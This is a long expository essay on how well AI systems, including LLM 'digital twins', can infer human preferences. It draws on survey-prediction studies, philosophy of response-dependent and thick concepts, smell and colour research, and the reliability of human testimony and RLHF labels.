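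*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both kinds of correlation for the same twins. Accuracy across 17 tasks ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, depending on the model. Correlations were medium to large within each person, but most were below 0.30 across people, and on about half the tasks the correlations across people were no better than those from random answers. Much of the apparent conflict between the studies therefore comes from the choice of measure.

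The interview transcripts directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for instance, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Adding people's answers to other survey questions raised the model's accuracy to 72.8%. With this fuller record, the model's answers matched the person's more often than they matched those of a simulation with no personal information, whereas Peng and colleagues had found the reverse. The variation in the model's answers also rose to 87% of the variation in people's real answers, from 70% with demographics alone. Detailed testimony can therefore reduce the distortions considerably, although it didn't eliminate any of those measured in the later study.

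### Which words help

More writing by a person doesn't always lead to better predictions. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. On openness to new experiences, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.50 with the posts and 0.58 without them. But even with the posts, the error was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people, compared with 0.2 for the most open quarter. The least open people are in the same position as Ada and Edith, since the model did well on average by giving answers that suited most of the group. Longer samples of writing did not reliably reduce the errors. The models were old, and later ones may get more out of the same posts.

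People's testimony is more useful when it is closely related to the preference being predicted. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) studied 301 young smokers who had each rated ten messages meant to help them quit. Given a smoker's profile and seven of her ratings, the best model versions predicted her exact rating of the other three messages, on a five-point scale, 45 to 49% of the time. Without her earlier ratings, no model exceeded 39%. Some of this gain may come from learning how generously each smoker tends to rate, which would improve the predictions without showing which messages suit her.

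Zhang and Ma found something similar with personality. Twins that had only the answers most relevant to the traits in question did nearly as well as twins with a person's full record. If the planner wants to know where Edith would like her mother's grave, one remark about her father's funeral is probably more useful than years of posts about football.

### Words and choices

Text predicts what people say better than what they do. Park and colleagues also had their participants play five games with real money, such as dividing a sum with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The newer model, given both the interview and the survey, had an error of 0.29, so the record that improved predictions of attitudes did not help here. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The researchers suggest that interviews may show how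 people see themselves and which values they express, but not how these translate into choices when money or reputation is at stake.

Twins also underestimate preferences that people act on but rarely defend in writing. In one standard problem that Zhang and Ma used, a vaccine carries a small risk but prevents a larger one. About 45% of people typically refuse it, because they would rather risk harm from doing nothing than from something they did. The twins refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time, depending on the model. A health service that relied on them to plan a vaccination campaign would expect far too few refusals. The refusals may reflect a mistake or a real preference about causing harm, but a model that doesn't predict them can't help anyone determine which.

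People's preferences also change with events, and the models tracked these changes poorly. Zhang and Ma compared twins with people surveyed repeatedly during the COVID-19 pandemic. Telling a model the date and what was happening usually made little difference to its accuracy, even though it generally recognised the events.

### Whose words

A model that learns from text gives most weight to whoever writes most, much as the chatbot Tay did to the people who talked to it most. Suppose 200 of the town's 4,000 residents write 80% of the online text about the graveyard, and all of them want the graves to face the hill, while everyone else wants them to face east. A model that estimated opinion from each view's share of the text would conclude that 80% of residents favour the hill, when only 5% do. Developers then change each group's weight again when they train the model on people's ratings of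 its answers.

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues expected models to be most accurate about English speakers in the West, and unable to model peoples who are missing from the training text, such as the Hadza of Tanzania. Even within the United States, they reported, most models failed to reflect people over 65 and the very religious. In recent work, some of these gaps shrank when a model had good information about the individual. In the later version of Park and colleagues' study, the difference in accuracy between education groups fell from 6.9 percentage points with demographics alone to 2.7 with interviews and surveys, and the difference between income groups from 3.7 to 2.6. But the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

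Evidence from outside English is thinner. Park and colleagues interviewed people only in English and in the United States. Zhang and Ma had twins write freely in English and Chinese. In both languages, twins with detailed personal information came closer to the themes people wrote about, but still differed from them in their use of language and in what was particular to each person. The European system shows that models can pick up real differences between groups, but it learned them in a region where pollsters have surveyed people for decades.

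When a group has written little about itself, a model may have to rely on what outsiders have written about it, and outsiders are often wrong. Mohammad Atari, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told PsyPost that people are not very good at judging other groups' moral values, and that American liberals and conservatives misread each other in predictable ways. More text from outsiders could make a model more confident without making it more accurate.

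The most direct remedy is to ask the people who are missing. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the two-hour interview and a first round of surveys and experiments, so doing the same for all 4,000 residents would cost $240,000. Shorter interviews might be nearly as good, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers removed 80% of each transcript. The planner could learn about the graves with far less, because residents who have never written about the hill can still answer a question about it.

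## Preferences that depend on human senses and feelings

If the planner asks Edith why her mother's grave should face the hill, she may say it would look wrong any other way. A surveyor could check which way the stone faces, but to check whether it looks wrong, he would have to rely on his own reaction or Edith's. Much of what people want depends on reactions like this, and a planner that has never seen a grave or missed anyone has none of its own.

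### Values that depend on a response

Philosophers call a property response-dependent if a thing has it because of how certain beings respond to that thing. On the simplest account,

x is funny if and only if x would amuse people in suitable conditions.

The "suitable conditions" rule out, for example, an audience that doesn't speak the language. How funny a joke book is depends on its readers, unlike how much it weighs. Rotting meat disgusts most people but attracts vultures, and neither reaction is a mistake.

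Some philosophers prefer a more demanding account, in which a joke is funny if it deserves to amuse people, whether or not it does. Counting laughs would then not be enough, because somebody would also have to judge which laughs were deserved. This distinction matters little for smells, since hardly anyone argues that a person ought to enjoy one. It matters more for respect for the dead, because residents who disagree about what is respectful give each other reasons.

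A preference is human-specific if it exists only because humans have particular senses, feelings or forms of life. Hens also like warmth, so a liking for warmth isn't human-specific, even though it depends on a response. Many of the intrinsic terms, r(o), in de Font-Reaulx's formula come from human-specific responses.

These preferences draw on different abilities. Preferences for smells and tastes require receptors that react to particular molecules and a brain that finds some of those reactions pleasant. Disgust often starts from the same senses but also involves an idea of contamination, so someone may refuse soup from a brand-new chamber pot even though they know it is clean. Boredom is a feeling that makes repetition unpleasant. Finding a view beautiful requires seeing it and enjoying the sight for its own sake. Enjoying a tune requires hearing and some sense of which note should come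 next.

Humour also relies on expectations, since many jokes lead the listener to expect one thing and then supply another. Most jokes assume the listener knows a good deal about how people behave. Embarrassment requires someone to imagine how he looks to others and to care about it. A man who waves back at a stranger and then realises she was waving to somebody behind him may blush, even if he will never see her again.

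Respect for the dead depends on people continuing to care about someone after she has died and treating a body or grave as still hers. Because the dead have no experiences, a planner that knew nothing about mourning and followed only the principle of equal consideration would have no reason to treat the graveyard differently from a stony field.

### Could an outsider learn the pattern?

In 1981, the philosopher John McDowell influentially argued that an outsider could not predict how people apply concepts like these. He was attacking non-cognitivism, the view that calling an act cruel at least partly expresses an attitude to it. "Cruel" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. According to Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, non-cognitivists claim that a thick concept can be split into a description and an attitude.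 If they are right, someone could learn the description alone and work out which acts people would call cruel, without evaluating anything.

McDowell saw no reason to assume that this is always possible. Someone who neither shares nor understands a community's evaluative outlook may be unable to see what the things it calls cruel have in common. Philosophers call this idea shapelessness. In *Shapelessness and the Thick*, Roberts (2011) argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be split has to accept it.

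Suppose an outsider tries to learn what a town's residents consider disrespectful to the dead. They object when a hiker eats lunch on a grave, but not when a widow eats a sandwich beside her husband's. They object to loud music in the graveyard, but not when a dead man's old brass band plays at his funeral. The outsider records the food, the noise and everyone's distance from the headstones. He can't work out from these records what the residents would think of a drone filming a burial, but a resident would know almost at once because she understands the point of the custom.

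In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000) think there must be a pattern in the descriptions of acts we judge right or wrong. We may judge a broken promise wrong, then right when we learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, then wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. Descriptive information changes the verdict each time. People also learn moral concepts from a finite number of examples and apply them to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that if the examples had nothing descriptive in common, a learner would have nothing to carry over to the next case. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against their argument.

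McDowell's supporters can answer that a human learner brings her own reactions to the examples. Adults correct a child a few times in the graveyard, and she works out the rest from her feelings about her grandmother. Her success therefore doesn't show that someone without human feelings could learn the concept from a few examples.

A learner's starting assumptions affect how much he can infer from examples. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts completely describe any act in the graveyard, and the residents' verdict depends only on those facts. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible acts, and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them into respectful and disrespectful. Suppose an outsider has seen the verdicts on 500 acts and treats every remaining way of sorting them as equally likely. For each of the other 524 acts, exactly half of the sortings that fit his evidence make it disrespectful, so he can only guess. Somebody could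 write out the pattern as a table of all 1,024 verdicts, but the outsider can't learn it from examples without assuming that some patterns are likelier than others, an assumption the child gets from human feelings.

Machine learning gives some support to each side. Developers train systems such as preference models on large numbers of human verdicts, and the systems then do fairly well on new cases. These systems can rely on a much weaker assumption than the child does, roughly that similar cases tend to get similar verdicts, because they have far more examples. Their success favours Jackson, Pettit and Smith, since a system without human feelings has learned a pattern that applies to new cases. But nobody can write that pattern down as a short description, as McDowell would expect. A language model is also an unusual outsider, because it learned from text by people who share the outlook.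 And when Schröder and colleagues changed a word or two in familiar moral scenarios, the models' answers often didn't reflect changes in meaning that people noticed.

McDowell's argument therefore seems strongest against the idea that the pattern can be derived. A planner with a complete physical description of the graveyard and a few general principles would have no way to find it. The argument is much less convincing against the idea that an outsider could learn the pattern from enough human verdicts, provided the new cases aren't too unlike the old ones.

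### What evolution could have made different

People might also have had quite different feelings. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to do something, or kinship as a reason to attack, would leave few descendants. On the whole, people value survival, favour their families and repay help.

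Street thinks people inherited basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, rather than moral judgments themselves. Considered judgments developed later from these tendencies. If people had evolved more like lions, males might have felt that circumstances sometimes called for killing another male's cubs, and females might not have held it against them. Or if people had evolved more like social insects, they might have thought their own survival was good only to the extent that it helped the community.

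Reflection wouldn't necessarily correct the values a creature starts with. Street argues that people can test their evaluative judgments only against their other evaluative judgments and the facts. A thoughtful insect would start from an insect's values. Similarly, an AI system that reasoned perfectly from premises that left out human feelings would have no particular reason to reach human conclusions.

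Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Realists can reply that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise these truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested that humans may have been selected for responding to reasons, much as cheetahs were for speed. If he was right, a clever machine might discover the same truths by itself. Street thinks it simpler to suppose that our ancestors' values led to useful behaviour, whether or not they were true. But this dispute hardly affects most of the preferences that depend on human senses, because someone who believes that torture is bad regardless of what anyone thinks can still doubt that there is an independent truth about the smell of fermented herring.

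Some human values also depend less on accident than others. Street explains concern for family and returning favours with evolutionary theories that apply to many species, and she notes that chimpanzees also seem moved to help those who have groomed them or shared food. A planner that knew only that people are social animals whose children grow up slowly could guess a fair amount of this, but it couldn't guess the same way that people enjoy puns. Like Dearnaley, Street warns that the details of these explanations are speculative.

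### Curiosity and boredom as one solution among many

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares apply a similar argument to machines. They question the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would come to share feelings such as curiosity because it would need them. They agree that every capable mind has to investigate things, since it would otherwise miss information it could use, but they think the human feeling is only one way to make a mind investigate.

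Another way is to calculate the value of information, which is the expected gain from finding something out minus the cost of finding out. Suppose that digging up an oddly coloured patch of ground costs 1, and that one such patch in twenty hides something worth 50. The average gain is 50/20 − 1 = 1.5, so a machine that did only this calculation would dig, without needing to enjoy digging or wonder what was there.

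Human curiosity doesn't match this calculation very well. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people were long happy to explain lightning by the anger of Thor, while students today are often bored by the far more useful mathematical explanation. A planner that assumed residents were curious about whatever would benefit them would stock the town library with useful books, such as drainage manuals, that few residents wanted to read.

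Boredom is another example. A mind that doesn't know which of several options is best has to try some of them before it settles on one, a problem researchers call the exploration–exploitation trade-off. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a powerful AI that wants only to eat tasty cheesecake. Given that goal, it might sensibly use up a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe, then turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake and eat that until the end of time.

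Suppose the town canteen can serve stew, which residents rate 10, or fish pie, which they rate 8. If they never got bored, the best menu would be stew every night. But if repeating the previous night's dish takes 5 off its rating, stew every night rates only 5 after the first night, while alternating the two dishes averages 9. The planner can't calculate this penalty from the taste of the stew. The penalty doesn't follow from the need to explore either, because the residents already know which dish they like best.

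The strongest reply is that some of these traits may be convergent, meaning that very different minds would develop them independently because they solve common problems well. A raccoon fiddling with a sealed container looks curious, but this is weak evidence that curiosity would appear in a mind with a separate origin, because raccoons and humans inherited much of their brains from the same ancestors. A more distant relative, such as the octopus, would be a better test, though it also evolved by natural selection. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring could develop its own instincts about what to investigate. They expect these to differ from human curiosity, and think the AI might later replace them with something more efficient.

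This disagreement is mostly about what an AI would care about, and a planner can take account of a feeling without sharing it. The cheesecake eater in the story knows that a human would find its life boring. If the reply about convergence is right, a planner could derive somewhat more about people from general principles, for instance that newcomers will try several bakeries before settling on one. It would still have to watch people or read about them to learn that they get tired of the best bakery.

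A planner has even less to start from with humour. Yudkowsky and Soares note that scientists still debate what humour evolved to do, so there isn't yet an agreed function to derive anything from.

### Colour for people who have never seen it

People, like AI systems, sometimes have to learn about human experience at second hand. The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. Someone who had only heard that marigolds are yellow might describe them correctly and still suppose that "yellow" referred to their texture.

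Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. As Barratt (2021) describes in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, they asked 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people for the usual colours of 54 objects, and how likely two objects of the same kind were to be the same colour. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match, and thought a match less likely for two books.

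The researchers then asked about an imaginary island full of things nobody had ever seen, such as green gems that the islanders used for power. Blind and sighted people again made similar guesses about which kinds of object would share a colour, and gave similar explanations. Roughly a third of each group explained natural colours by a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. For things like stop signs, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see.

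Someone who can't see color has to be told that bananas are yellow, because nothing else she knows about bananas implies it. But she can infer from how fruit grows that two bananas are probably the same color. Similarly, a planner that understood funerals could infer that the graves in one town probably all face the same way, but not that they face east.

People also learn some of the stranger associations through language, such as the tendency to judge red heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age made the same judgment, but less strongly.

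Blind people share some, but not all, of sighted people's judgments about size and colour. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), blind and sighted participants in one study agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but they didn't treat colour as important enough to use when asked to sort them into groups.

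Blind people lack one sense but have all the ordinary human feelings, and they often talk with sighted people, who can correct them. So these experiments suggest that language can convey a lot, but they can't show what it would convey to a learner with no senses or feelings.

### What language models recover from words

Language models come closer to that case. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared four models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings. People had rated, for example, how exciting they found the idea of a flower, and how much they experienced it by smelling or through movements of the torso. The researchers gave the models nearly the same instructions, then tested whether a model's ratings resembled an individual person's as closely as another person's did.

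| Kind of rating | Comparisons in which models did as well as people |
|---|---|
| Not tied to one sense, such as good or bad, exciting or calm | 16 of 28 |
| The senses, including smell and taste | 4 of 24 |
| Movements of parts of the body | 2 of 20 |

GPT-4 did best, passing on all seven ratings that weren't tied to a sense, four of the six senses and two of the five kinds of movement. It was trained on images as well as text, and its advantage over the older, text-only GPT-3.5 was largest on ratings closely connected with sight. The same was true, less clearly, of Google's Gemini compared with its text-only predecessor. This suggests that training on images helps, although the newer models may have differed in many other ways.

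The first line of the table may matter most to a planner, because whether people think of a flower as good or bad is much closer to a preference than how much they experience it through smell. Even GPT-3.5's ratings of good and bad correlated with people's average ratings at about 0.90. A model can apparently learn from text that people like roses while poorly estimating how much smell matters to their experience of one. Such a model would choose flowers well for the town square but badly for residents who can't see.

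Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, regard such comparisons as a useful way to separate the contributions of language and the senses, since people normally learn from both. Qiu (2025) is more optimistic about language alone, reporting that a model trained only to predict text can develop concepts that are organised much like people's and match human judgments and patterns of brain activity. Some of the gaps that Xu and colleagues found may be easy to reduce. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) cites work by Wu, Conde, Reviriego and Brysbaert in which further training on some of the human sensory ratings substantially improved models.

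Newer models show a different weakness. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". In the first experiment, the models listed four properties or situations in response to each of 293 words. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and mere word association. They then checked whether the words that led people to mention emotions also led the models to do so, and did the same for the other categories.

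The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, while the expected correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. Models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. They resembled each other more than they resembled people, and larger models were not reliably better. The people had answered about German words and the models about English translations, which may have lowered the models' correlation with people. However, in a second experiment based on a different study, the corresponding correlations were 0.33 and 0.91.

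The same models did much better when asked directly about a named dimension, such as emotion, morality, or taste and smell. When they rated how strongly 751 nouns related to each dimension, the best model reached 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. The researchers also found internal features in one family of models that tracked some of these dimensions, and strengthening those features made the models mention such things more often. So the models have much of the knowledge but don't use it the way people do unless prompted, a little like the blind participants who could name a fruit's colour but didn't sort by it.

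These experiments are about words and don't measure how well a model predicts preferences. Still, they suggest that a planner asked an open question about what matters at a funeral might list hymns, coffins and flowers but leave out how it feels to stand there. Asking it directly how much mourners would mind a car park next to the grave would probably work better, but someone would have to think of that question first.

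### How much of a smell's appeal is in the molecule

Smell is a good test of how well researchers can infer preferences from data, because they can describe a molecule completely without mentioning anyone's feelings about it. In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022) presented ten smells to 225 people in nine non-Western communities, including hunter-gatherers, small-scale farmers and city dwellers. Participants sniffed each smell from a pen-like device and ranked all ten from most to least pleasant, which worked even in communities where people don't use numerical ratings.

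| Source of the variation in rankings | Share |
|---|---|
| Which molecule it was | 41% |
| Individual differences, including errors and noise | 54% |
| Culture | 6% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) To check that the method could detect a cultural effect, the researchers shuffled the smell names differently for each community, so that each community seemed to have its own taste. Culture then accounted for 41% of the variation.

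Individual rankings agree less than this might suggest. Ten smells make 45 pairs, and two people from the same community put about 66% of the pairs in the same order, compared with about 64% for people from different communities and 50% for guessing. But the differences between individuals largely cancel out in an average, so the communities' average rankings correlated at 0.82. As with survey answers, a group's average is much easier to predict than one person's ranking.

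Arshamian and colleagues then used a model that predicted how pleasant a molecule smells from several thousand of its physical and chemical properties. It was trained on New Yorkers' ratings of 466 other smells. For each community, the model's predictions matched the average ranking more closely than a randomly chosen member's ranking did. The model can't smell, so at least this response-dependent value has a pattern that an outsider can learn from plain descriptions, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect. But the model needed people's ratings to find the pattern, and it couldn't have worked out from chemistry alone which end of the scale was pleasant.

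The 41% shouldn't be taken as a general figure, because it depends on which smells the researchers chose. New Yorkers had rated these smells from unpleasant to pleasant, so the molecule mattered more than it would among ten similar smells. The researchers also used single molecules, which lack the associations that come with food. Swedes, for example, enjoy fermented herring, though others have described its smell as the most repulsive in the world. The agreement between cultures also doesn't prove that people are born with these tastes, since they might share the relevant experiences.

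Other studies broadly agree that culture plays a small role. *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception* (2025) covers 909 people in 16 regions and 12 aspects of smell, such as pleasantness, intensity and perceived edibility. Region explained 8 to 10% of the variation and affected ratings of intensity more than ratings of pleasantness. Experience also has some influence. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* (2026) cites evidence that the Hadza prefer tastes that are common in their diet. *An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population* (2012) reports that perfume users in New York gave higher ratings to some smells used in perfumes, though they may have bought perfume because they already liked those smells. Some individual differences are probably genetic. An Advanced Science News article, *Does smell preference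 depend on culture?*, gives the example of coriander. Some people who like it may have a particular genetic signature.

Culture may influence which faces people find beautiful more than which smells they like. Arshamian and colleagues cite an estimate that culture could account for up to half of the variation in judgments of facial attractiveness, and individual taste for around 40%. We would therefore have less reason to trust a planner's predictions outside New York if it had learned from New Yorkers which faces people find beautiful than if it had learned which smells they like.

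Jokes present a further difficulty because they depend on surprise, so a person rarely finds the same joke as funny the second time. Predicting laughter requires information about what the audience already knows and expects, as well as the words of the joke. Developers could train a model on people's choices between pairs of jokes, just as they do with answers to questions. Those choices would show which jokes most raters found funnier, but not whether a particular audience had already heard them.

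### Which preferences resist what

Human senses and feelings make a preference hard to derive from principle, but they don't usually prevent a system from inferring it from data.

| Preference | What general principles suggest | What data can add | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell and taste | People avoid rotten food | Average likings, even for new molecules | One resident's tastes |
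| Disgust | People avoid sources of disease | Which harmless things also disgust people | Reactions to unfamiliar things |
| Beauty | Very little | Average judgments within a culture | One resident's taste, and other cultures |
| Boredom | People explore before they settle | How soon they tire of something | How they would feel about a very different life |
| Humour | Almost nothing | Which jokes amuse most people | What this audience will find surprising |
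| Embarrassment | People hide faults that could cost them | Which harmless slips make them blush | What a particular person would rather hide |
| Respect for the dead | Almost nothing | Existing customs and what they seem to protect | Cases that the custom has never covered |

Disgust is the easiest of these to derive, at least in part. An animal that can catch diseases from rotten food and animal waste benefits from avoiding them, and *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* cites some evidence that people agree more about unpleasant smells than pleasant ones. Many species also share likes and dislikes for smells, so a planner with data only on other animals could make some reasonable guesses about humans. It would be bad at predicting how people react to the chamber pot, which poses no risk of disease, unless it had also learned something about how people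 think of contamination.

Only some embarrassment can be derived from the fact that any agent that depends on others' goodwill has a reason to hide its faults. The planner might work out from this that patients would prefer the door of the sexual health clinic not to open onto the market square. But it doesn't explain why the man who waved at a stranger blushed, since he had nothing to lose. A planner could learn about such cases from novels and diaries, which are full of them. Inferring embarrassment from behaviour would be harder, because somebody who takes the long way round to the clinic's back door may only be avoiding the queue, and people seldom volunteer the real reason.

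Boredom is usually easy to infer, because people complain about it and stop doing whatever bores them. It is harder to infer in situations no one has experienced. For example, we can't tell from existing records whether people who lived for a thousand years would eventually get bored with gardens.

Respect for the dead comes closest to resisting both derivation and inference. A planner can't derive it from equal consideration, except through the feelings of the living, and can't infer from records of the old customs how the residents would make a choice they have never faced. Many of them may not yet have a preference between east and the hill, in which case the planner couldn't infer one however much it knew about them. Walking Edith round the new site and showing her both directions might give her a preference, much as a few weeks with a pool may make a mink want to swim.

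## What human testimony can and cannot supply

Suppose Edith has now walked round the new site and says that her mother's grave should face the hill. The planner can treat this as evidence of what she wants, though she may be wrong about herself or feel differently by spring. It can also treat her words as a decision. Edith is entitled to choose which way the grave faces, so her choice settles the matter, even if the planner estimates that the sunrise would probably have pleased her more.

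Even a planner that could predict Edith's preferences perfectly would still need her decision, just as the surgeon needs his patient's consent.

### Evidence and decisions

Most kinds of testimony can serve either purpose.

| Testimony | As evidence of what people want | As a decision about what will count |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Edith likes one drawing of the graveyard better than another | She picks a plot |
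| Rating | Residents give the wall an average of two out of five | They agree that any plan scoring below three goes back to the architect |
| Reason | A resident explains that a wall would hide the view | The council accepts loss of a view as grounds for objecting |
| Interview | An hour's conversation shows what a resident cares about | She corrects the summary and signs it |
| Written principle | A charter shows what its authors thought important at the time | The charter binds the planner until residents amend it |

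Developers often collect testimony as evidence and then use it as a decision. When a paid rater picks the better of two answers, the company records her choice as evidence of what people prefer. But the model learns to give answers the raters prefer, so the raters help decide how it treats everyone else. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that these raters are few, and that an even smaller group of employees tells them what to look for. A company adopts a written constitution for a model as a decision, but the model still has to treat the text as evidence of what its writers meant.

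Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who propose standards that people would decide on by negotiating, also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, a choice recorded without its reasons is poor evidence of what someone would prefer in a new case, because it leaves out the reasons that would carry over.

### Testimony as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a single way to learn from almost anything a person says or does. They treat it as a choice from a set of options, and assume that she tends to choose options that lead the robot to do what she wants. The robot therefore has to know what else she could have said or done, and what each option would mean for its own behaviour. A grounding function, ψ, supplies that second piece of information by matching each option to something the robot might do. The probability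 that she chooses option c is then

P(c | r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where r is a possible reward function and the sum covers every option c′ open to her. This is the noisy-choice rule again, applied to words and gestures as well as actions. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function, multiplies it by P(c | r), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

If someone switches a robot off when she could have left it running, the robot can infer that she would rather have it stand still than finish what it was doing. If she tells it not to go into the water, it could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted that would probably have told it to stay put. Jeon and colleagues also cite evidence that people praise and scold robots relative to their expectations, so a scolding means that the robot did worse than the person expected, though it may still have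 done fairly well.

The options a speaker had in mind are often hard to know. In the old town, the elder told the planner that the dead have always faced the hill. Her choice of words is good evidence that the hill is what matters if she considered mentioning the sunrise and chose the hill instead, but it is hardly evidence if the sunrise never crossed her mind. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may guess the set of options wrongly and so infer the wrong rewards. They add that a robot with a mistaken model of people could end up with a worse reward function than one a designer wrote by hand.

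The method can combine several kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, if each is independent of the others given the reward function. In simulations, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later.

### A cheap burial

Suppose the council offers families a cheap burial that leaves out the usual rite, and one family turns it down. They may find even the low price too high, or they may object to losing the rite. A council planner initially gives each explanation a probability of 0.5. A refusal is equally likely under either explanation, so both probabilities stay at 0.5.

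The family then adds that they would refuse the burial even if it were free. The planner estimates that a family would say this with probability 0.7 if the rite matters to them, and 0.1 if only the cost does. The probability that the rite matters is now

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.875

One sentence has therefore told the planner far more than the refusal did, because it concerns an offer that the council never made.

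But poor families may not want to admit that they can't afford a funeral. If they would often say the same thing to seem respectable, with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the result is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.58

and the planner has learned very little. Nothing in the family's sentence shows whether 0.1 or 0.5 is the better estimate. The planner could ask a resident who knows what people in the town are ashamed of, or find out how many families who once said such things later accepted free burials. Even then, it would need a normative assumption to decide whether wanting to seem respectable is one of the family's values or an obstacle to them.

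### When people misreport themselves

The family in this example knows what it wants, even if it hides its preferences. In other cases, people report their preferences sincerely but get them wrong.

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of face photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. This is called choice blindness. In later experiments on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

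Wu repeated the experiment with the kind of task used to train language models. Fifty people read pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. Four times per person, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant rejected an answer that called Lucifer a planet, then praised it as "specific and accurate" after the swap.

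This doesn't show that the original choices were wrong. A company stores a rater's choice as soon as she makes it, and nobody swaps it afterwards. The participants also had little reason to care about either answer, and they couldn't see the two side by side when they explained themselves. The experiment casts more doubt on the reasons people give for their choices. Wu also describes an older study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but they explained their choices by differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

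If unreliable labels enter the training data, developers may not notice. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random, a model trained on them lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on the standard test. Reversing the labels on close calls did much more harm than reversing the clear ones, and raters' preferences are likely to be weakest on close calls.

The wording of a question can also produce the preference it is supposed to measure. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles such as these:

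- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1;
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Two gambles, a safer one and a riskier one with a larger prize, are each worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer gamble when asked which they would rather play, but put a higher price on the riskier one when asked the lowest price at which they would sell each. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier gamble every time they had chosen the safer one. The usual explanation is that people pay more attention to the size of the prize when they name a price. If so, a planner that asked residents how much they would pay for each building site might get a different ranking from one that asked them to choose.

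*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment that used this effect deliberately. Algorithms that learn from comparisons have to assume what people are comparing, such as the total reward in a short clip of behaviour, or how far the decisions in it fell short of the best ones. Changing only the wording of the question made people's answers fit the algorithm's assumption more closely, and the rewards learned from those answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often. Rewording the question is useful when the task has a right answer and the original question was unclear. It is riskier when graves are involved, because a planner that asked which layout used the land better would get consistent answers but might never learn about the hill.

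People also adjust what they want to what they can get. In a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health. Only 2.5% of widows did, though they were generally more deprived. The economist Amartya Sen, who drew attention to the survey, argued that the women had learned to expect very little. Similarly, a resident who has always lived in a damp house may sincerely tell the planner that damp doesn't bother her, even though it may be harming her lungs.

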